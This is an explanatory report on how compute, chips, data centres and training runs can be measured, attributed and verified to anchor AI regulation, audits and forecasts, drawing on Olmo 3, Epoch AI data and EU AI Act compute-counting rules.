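# Which inputs to AI progress can be observed well enough to anchor oversight

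## The five inputs and what it means to observe them

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves through five inputs: computing power, data, algorithmic insight, skilled people, and the tools that developers apply to a model after its main training run. These inputs interest regulators, auditors and forecasters largely because developers must secure chips, collect data and hire staff well before there is a model to test or any harm from its use to observe. An anchor is an observable quantity used as the basis for a legal duty, an audit or a forecast. Whether an input makes a good anchor depends on how well outsiders can see it and how much they can learn from it about the finished model.

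### From chips and data to a working model

"Compute" can mean either computing work or the capacity to do it, and the two are easy to confuse. A chip's capacity is its speed in operations per second, while the work in a training run is the total number of operations that all its chips perform. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed.

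Making a model takes several stages, which overlap in practice. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. Chips and data came first. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the team had a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. It put together a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web material, scientific PDFs and other sources.

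Pre-training came next, the large run that produces a base model. The model predicts the next token of a text, the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and this repeats across the data. Olmo 3 32B went through 5.5 trillion tokens in about nine and a half days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short runs followed, one using text chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other getting the model used to long documents.

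Algorithmic insight goes into the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the recipe for mixing data. It can advance without growth in any other input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind most leading models, used roughly the data and compute that were already available.

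Post-training is everything a developer does to the model after that. The Olmo team trained the base model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse ones. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass a check. This took about nine days. The whole sequence lasted 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

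In the last stage, use, developers connect the model to other software, such as web search or programs that let it carry out a task in many steps, and every answer consumes run-time compute. Developers also keep updating the model after release, so the sequence has no definite end. People work at every stage; the Olmo 3 report, for example, lists 67 authors. Sastry and colleagues therefore treat talent as a secondary input that acts through data, algorithms and compute.

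The 56 days cover only the path that succeeded. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family, which also includes a smaller model. The final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, and the other 82% went to experiments, trial settings and failed runs. Beyond that total, the Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip, at another supercomputer, to generate synthetic training data, so part of the data was itself produced with compute.

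### Three tests of an observation

A quantity is measurable if it has a unit and a procedure by which two competent people would reach nearly the same number. For example, US law limits lead to 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of children's products, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts, and two laboratories testing the same toy should agree on whether it exceeds that limit. The Olmo figures show that a clear unit is not enough. Until someone decides what to count, two people with the same logs could correctly report either 1.5 million or 8.3 million chip-hours.

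An input is attributable if an observer can trace it to a particular organisation and a particular model. A radar gun can show that a car was speeding, but without a number plate the police can't tell whom to fine. Attribution is often difficult in AI because developers rent their chips, and the electricity meter belongs to a data centre owner who has other customers. Tracing compute to a model is a separate problem from tracing it to a company. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model took about 1.12 million chip-hours to train and then served as the starting point for two different finished models, so those hours belong to both.

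External verifiability means that someone who does not trust the developer can check the developer's figure. A shop scale is externally verifiable because an inspector can test it with a known weight. *The California Report* cites New York as a warning of what happens without such checks. Companies there decided for themselves whether a rule on AI covered them, and the result was widespread "null compliance", meaning that outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing was exempt or had neglected the rule.

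An input that passes one test may still fail the next. For example, a developer can count the tokens in its training set exactly, but an outsider without the files cannot confirm the count.

### Whether the input tracks capability

An input could pass all three tests and still be useless. The number of people on a company's payroll is easy to count, belongs to a named employer and leaves tax records. But *The California Report* observes that some of the most important AI developers have few employees, and that a rule based on headcount would cover large established firms that are only trying AI out. A fourth test is therefore whether the model becomes more capable as the input increases.

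Heim and Koessler's case for compute rests on three links. More training compute goes with lower loss, which is the model's average error on its training task. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The first link is the best established. Researchers have found scaling laws in which loss falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly as a power law, so each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. The other two links are weaker. Skill at a particular task can jump suddenly or, for some tasks, get worse for a while as loss improves, and risk also depends on who has the model and how well society can cope with misuse. Because every link is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, though they favour it as a regulatory measure.

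The chain also holds only among models of a similar kind. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the counterexample of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human. Its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

Measures more closely tied to risk are usually harder to use. Direct tests of capability, for example, are closer to risk than any input is, but they are harder to run and to agree on. The right balance between closeness to risk and ease of use depends on what the observer wants the number for.

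### What a regulator, an auditor and a forecaster each need

A regulator that wants developers to report themselves needs a clear number early. Legislators have mostly chosen a training-compute threshold, measured in FLOP, above which duties apply. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares such thresholds with speed limits, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is arbitrary. The regulator does need an early determination time, which *The California Report* discusses as the moment a quantity first becomes measurable. Developers estimate training compute before a run in order to budget for it. Capability test results exist only after training, and user numbers only after release, when it is too late to require developers to handle their training data in a certain way. A crude number can suffice for this purpose if its consequences are limited. Heim and Koessler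 advise using an easily measured quantity as a first filter that triggers notification and closer study, and basing more demanding obligations on better evidence.

Auditors can take longer and ask for more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It defines verification more narrowly, as confirming that a specific claim is true, and gives a training-compute figure as an example. An auditor therefore needs to compare the company's compute allocation records, governance documents and staff interviews with one another. The less the auditor has to rely on the company's own information, the more confidence the audit provides. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. In January 2026 they judged that the two highest, which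 come closest to ruling out deliberate deception, were not yet feasible.

In the Olmo example, the chip-hours of the final runs might be enough to decide whether a developer must report. But an auditor who relied on that figure to learn how the cluster was used over the year would miss four-fifths of its use.

Forecasters need the relation between an input and the results to stay stable instead. They can work with a figure that is consistently wrong, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows whether its owner is gaining weight. But if developers find a way to get the same capability from half the compute, a forecast based on compute will be wrong even if the compute was measured correctly.

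### The case for compute, and two comparisons

Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, make the best-known argument that one input, compute, is easier to govern than the rest. They base it on four properties they attribute to compute.

Compute is detectable because training at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the building that houses it needs permits and a large power connection. Compute is also excludable, because a chip is a physical object that does one job at a time, and whoever holds it can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict once published, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption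 method.

Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with talent, for which measures such as citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. Finally, the supply chain for chips is concentrated. In early 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, and TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so new suppliers cannot appear quickly.

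These properties only partly match the three tests. Excludability concerns control rather than observation, and it helps an observer mainly with attribution. A cloud provider that can shut a customer out also knows, as Heim and colleagues note, how many chips the customer uses, of what type and when. More importantly, the four properties apply mainly to installed chips, whereas a FLOP threshold concerns operations performed. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. They also concede that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-intensive branch of AI, biases their analysis towards finding compute important.

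Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for rival states to check each other's AI projects without exposing secrets. They compare resources by two properties that make checking less intrusive, specialisation and physical footprint. Inspectors can leave unrelated activities alone if a resource is used for little besides large-scale AI, and they don't need to search every laptop if they are looking for something bulky. In the table, the first four columns of ratings come from Sastry and colleagues and the last two from Baker and colleagues.

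| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply | Specialised to large-scale AI | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Relatively | Small |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Somewhat | Medium |
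| Electricity | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | No | Varies |

Algorithms score surprisingly well on specialisation because leading developers increasingly keep their own methods and use them mainly at large scale. Data scores lower because small projects use similar collections of text. Electricity has many other uses, but AI data centres concentrate unusually high demand in a small area and often have their own substations. Water is the weakest candidate. Evaporative cooling consumes roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt-hour, but other cooling systems need none. The cluster that trained Olmo 3 had closed-loop cooling, and Morrison and colleagues put its on-site water consumption at zero. All the water they attributed to running the chips was used to generate the electricity.

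Neither comparison has a row for post-training tools, a reasonable omission in early 2024. Sastry and colleagues wrote that post-training typically needs much less compute than pre-training, and Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute. Even for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, the last two steps of post-training took about 97,000 chip-hours, less than a tenth of the base model's total. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that since January 2025 capability gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs.

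## Chips, data centres and power seen from outside

Before an AI chip is used for training, it is made in a few specialised factories, sold, usually shipped across a border, and installed in a building with a large electricity supply. Most of these steps leave records, which analysts combine to estimate how many chips exist, where they are and who owns them. These estimates cover installed chips and don't measure the operations the chips perform.

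### The paper trail of a chip

Tracking AI chips from outside starts with production capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, and that no one matches TSMC's scale in the advanced packaging these chips need. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates how much memory, packaging and silicon wafer a given volume of chips uses in its *Data on AI chip components* (2026). It compares these amounts with world supply, which can rule out sales estimates that imply more memory than the world produces.

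Company accounts are the main evidence for chip sales. Chip designers do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, it starts with quarterly revenue from AI computing products, which totalled $111 billion from February to October 2025. It splits this among chip models, mostly using executives' statements to investors, and divides each share by an estimated average price. Prices are the weakest part of the estimate, because press and analyst reports disagree and some of the revenue comes from complete servers. For a chip of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Epoch used a range of $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

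Nvidia later provided a test of this method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is about 2% below Huang's because the overestimate for Hopper partly offsets the underestimate for Blackwell. The error would be larger in computing power, since Blackwell chips are faster.

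The evidence is thinner for other designers. Google buys its own TPU chips through Broadcom. To estimate how many it buys, Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, then divides by a price built up from production costs and profit margins. Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

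Customs records also show the destination country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses them to put the United States' share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. An export licence application should also name the buyer and the intended use. But a licence records only what is planned, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that export controls alone give officials no way to check who uses a chip after the sale or to detect its diversion through a third country.

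### From cooling fans to a capacity estimate

Once chips reach a data centre, the main outside evidence comes from local records and photographs. Epoch AI maintains a database of large AI data centres, which it finds through news reports, company announcements, satellite images and its own earlier research. Permits are among the most useful documents. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Generator capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less.

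Satellite images show how far construction has got and what equipment is on the site. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation help distinguish a data centre from similar-looking warehouses and factories, few of which have all three. Almost all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a guide to how much power its computers use.

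Epoch's analysts estimate a data centre's IT power, the power available to servers and networking, from its cooling equipment. They count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then multiply that capacity by the number of units and divide by a factor that accounts for heat from sources other than computing equipment. At one building of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

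The specifications suggest that such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had reference values, its results fell between 77% and 118% of them, but this was not a fully independent test because Epoch had used the same values to tune the model. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

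Power estimates are more reassuring when different kinds of evidence agree. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. It is less clear whether another team would get the same answer from the same satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse them.

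### How many chips fit in 100 megawatts

The last step, estimating the number of chips from a site's power, depends on how much power each chip needs. A convenient figure for an H100 is 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, which implies about 71,000 chips at a 100 MW site. The 1.4 kW figure is double the chip's rated 700 watts, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

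Adding up the components gives a higher figure. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each, based on the datasheet for Nvidia's own server. Epoch AI adds 14% to server power for other computing equipment. It then adds a further 20% for cooling and other building loads at peak times at the largest cloud companies' sites, or 40% elsewhere.

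| What the power figure includes | Power per H100 | H100s in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Server only | 1.3 kW | 77,000 |
| Twice the chip's rated power | 1.4 kW | 71,000 |
| Server and other computing equipment | 1.48 kW | 67,000 |
| The same, plus peak building loads at a large cloud company | 1.78 kW | 56,000 |
| The same, plus peak building loads elsewhere | 2.07 kW | 48,000 |

A 100 MW data centre can run about 70,000 chips if the 100 MW is IT power, but nearer to 50,000 if it is the peak demand of the whole site. An observer therefore has to know which of the two a permit or announcement refers to.

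The type of chip can matter even more. Analysts usually express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed, and newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated in September 2026 that the Omaha site held 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 84,000 per 100 MW. Epoch projects 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028, or about 229,000 per 100 MW. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. When no one has disclosed the type, Epoch assumes that a new building contains whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

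### Owners and tenants

Knowing what a site contains does not establish who uses it, though its owner is easier to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on Epoch's data, report that analysts could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024.

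Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* cautions that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for any particular building are often secret. Large cloud companies also run their own AI projects. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though the site's owner is certain.

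Estimates for individual developers are much less precise than the world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimating OpenAI's chips from the megawatts the company added each year, assuming that they powered the mix of chips Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. Google DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate because Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI could only narrow DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 to between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That range is enough to show that DeepMind was among the developers with the most compute in the world, but it is too wide for an auditor to base much on.

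### Smuggled chips and location checks

Ownership records also fail when chips change hands illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a grey market has developed in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

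Epoch reached this figure by estimating smuggling from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it started with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legal channels. It lowered this number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors. This gave 700,000.

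The two results are similar, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rest on guesses. The most important is the share of diverted compute that journalists and authorities had found. Epoch assumed it was between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, an indictment accuses several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

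Other estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter *ChinaTalk* estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. The *ChinaTalk* estimate started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the think tank's method, so the three estimates don't independently confirm one another.

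Direct documentation covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million in total. C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an undercount, but the modelled estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips still rests largely on inference.

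Location checks on the chips would replace some of that inference with measurement. In one common design, a trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, who says that Nvidia's processors already contain the key needed to verify their location. It also cites the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which estimates that a rollout could take as little as six months and would need 100 to 500 servers near major data centres. At about $25,000 a year each, the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The Chip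 Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, called for location checks on export-controlled chips within 180 days of enactment. Sceptics of such a short deadline say that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, which would matter if the existing keys were not enough.

A successful check would confirm that a chip is near the location its buyer declared. If a chip stopped responding, the exporter would know that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone. The check also would not identify the chip's user, who could be a Chinese customer renting it in a data centre outside China. US rules generally permit such rentals, and Epoch's smuggling figures exclude them.

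### Undeclared sites

Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The rest is mostly uncatalogued, not necessarily hidden. Epoch gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and expects many sites below 100 MW to be missing. Coverage of China is particularly uneven. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because information about the country's computing infrastructure is limited. Even so, a site's capacity can be estimated from a distance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a study of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, whose capacity Epoch puts at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

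The chance that anyone would notice a large undeclared site depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that observers could find most sites above about 10 MW if the owner made no effort to conceal them. Part of their evidence is a test of Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images, which detected every site above 10 MW and missed all four below. The test included only those four smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their cut-off rests on this single analysis. They also equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. At the higher power figures in the table above, 10 MW would supply only about 5,000 to 7,000 actual H100s.

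A cut-off in this range has a physical basis. Sites of 10 MW and more tend to use cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which is unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Sites of around 1 MW can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, a manageable list for investigators, but 10,000 to 30,000 with more than 0.1 MW.

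Deliberate concealment makes all this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they do not rule it out. Their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster is on the order of a million chips, which is the world total minus the chips that analysts have traced or probably could trace. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips under an agreement that gave them access to the manufacturers' customer records. The untraced 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would still be about 300,000.

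The probability of finding a particular hidden site would also depend on informants and intelligence agencies, so neither figure measures it. Baker and colleagues treat searching for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones. To find hidden sites, they would rely on methods such as whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images and open-source information only as supplements.

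### Training spread over many sites

Even an open project can spread its chips over several sites, as Meta's Prometheus cluster does, and an observer who measured only one of them would underestimate the project. The greater concern is training across many small sites, which Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes as one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. The total compute would still be large, but no single site would need enough power or cooling to stand out.

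If training were spread across smaller sites, production and sales records would still be useful, because the chips would still have to come from the same few factories. The sites would also need to exchange data during training. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, but warns that a competent adversary might evade detection. Small sites are mostly a future problem, because relatively few large data centres now contain the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance.

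### Capacity and use

Outside observers can establish fairly well who is able to train a leading model, because few organisations have access to enough chips. Barnett puts the requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a site of that size is visible from the time the land is cleared. A regulator could use a list of these organisations to decide whom to ask for a report. It would have to update the list often, because the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

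Outside observation gives much less evidence of what anyone has trained. A long training run draws high power for a sustained period, but so do climate simulations and financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify one as the other. The same chips can also be used to train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next, so even a perfect chip count sets only an upper limit on the training that could have taken place. The Olmo 3 team's switch from 512 chips to 1,024 during pre-training would appear in the cluster's logs but not in an overhead photograph of the building.

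## Counting the compute in a training run

Calculating the number of operations in a training run from the number of chips requires knowing how long the chips ran and how heavily they were used, both of which a developer can read from its own records. The developer can also calculate the operations from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare these two methods in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

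### Two methods

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips in use, the peak speed of each chip, the training time in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips fall short of their peak because they sometimes wait for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the usual range for language models. The peak speed has to be the one for the number format used in training. Chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who used the wrong datasheet figure would be off by about a factor of two.

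The parameter method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by 6, the number of operations each parameter requires per token. When the model makes a prediction, it multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards from the error, using two operations to pass the error back to the previous layer and two more to work out how the parameter should change.

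This shortcut assumes that a model uses every parameter exactly once for each token. Mixture-of-experts models don't, because they contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The formula still works for these models if the developer counts only the active parameters. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. With 2.5 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP using the active parameters and 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times as much, using all 16 billion.

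Other exceptions need a different multiplier or an extra term. If a developer freezes some parameters during fine-tuning, those parameters take four operations per token, because the program doesn't calculate a change for them. The simple formula also ignores the work that long documents add in the attention layers, where the model relates each token to others in the text. The error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where only about 5% of training used very long texts, Erben and colleagues compare the simple result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

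Reinforcement learning can cause a much larger error, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. The extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a count that covered only the learning would miss over 99% of the compute.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it covers every technique that runs on the developer's own chips and reveals less about the model's design and dataset size. But it can't separate operations by purpose when several jobs share a chip, so they would have developers report the results of both methods and average them. For 23 models with enough published detail, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

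However, the two methods are not fully independent. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the tokens processed per second and the model's architecture, and the parameter method relies on much the same information. Comparing the two figures is therefore more useful for catching arithmetic mistakes than for catching a false description of the model.

### One run counted both ways

A hypothetical model has 200 billion active parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the hardware method, assume the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100 with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reaches the same total in 69 days.

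Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers for an outsider to guess. The same chips running for the same 69 days would perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.0 × 10²⁵ at 50%. Utilisation in real runs varies even more, including between stages. Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured an average of 21% in pre-training, 14% while the model was learning to handle long documents, and 8% in the stage after that.

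*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for legal and other professional work, gives much higher utilisation figures, from 35% in one stage of reinforcement learning to 85% in continued pre-training. The 85% is well above the usual range. The models' developers started from Alibaba's Qwen models and trained them further. They measured utilisation on their smaller model and applied the same rates to the larger one, calculating a total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given less than half that total.

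The same calculation can be used to estimate how large a site a developer needs. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 3,200 of these chips, which would draw 4.5 MW at 1.4 kW each. At 2.07 kW per chip, the highest figure in the earlier table, which includes peak building loads, they would draw 6.7 MW. Both results are below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect observers to find most sites. A run can therefore reach the EU threshold without a conspicuous building, and a regulator that relied on satellite images could miss it.

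### What belongs in the total

Neither method determines which operations count. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Erben and colleagues propose counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to changes in the final model's parameters. Their test also covers computation that produces training material specific to the model's current state, such as the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

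Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute. Such an operation can have a noticeable effect while using very little compute. When the Allen Institute trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, this step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model. The average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would therefore allow a regulator with a particular concern to ask for the details of a small operation.

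Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities when checking it against the 10²⁵ threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, but they set out the interpretation that the Commission will enforce. For models outside the higher-risk class, the Commission uses a narrower count, limited to compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so one model can have two correct totals.

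| Use of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
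| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a separate reward model | Leave out | Usually leave out |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Leave out | Leave out |
| Merging separately trained models | Count the training of the merged weights | Count a shared base once, plus the separate training of each model |

The Commission excludes compute, such as that used in failed experiments, if it improves a model only through the lessons people learn from it. For Olmo 3, most of the 82% of chip-hours used outside the final runs would not count toward the legal total. This rule makes the count easier to attribute to one model, but it also lets a developer use a lot of compute to find an efficient recipe and report only the final run.

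The main disagreement is over synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable data, because such data resembles human-written text that a developer could buy and because an auditor could not easily tell which model had produced it. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble supports counting it. This compute can be substantial. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, but calls this an extreme case.

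A developer may also be unable to count the compute used to generate training tasks and environments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 3,500 H100-hours for this work, plus about $2,800 in fees for using closed models. The chip-hours are easy to convert into FLOP, but the fees are not, because the developer can't tell from the price of a model's output how many operations produced it.

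In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, and neither set of rules adds the teacher's training to the student's total. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. A low total is therefore weak evidence that a distilled model has low capability. Erben and colleagues would at least count the operations the teacher performs while the student learns from it.

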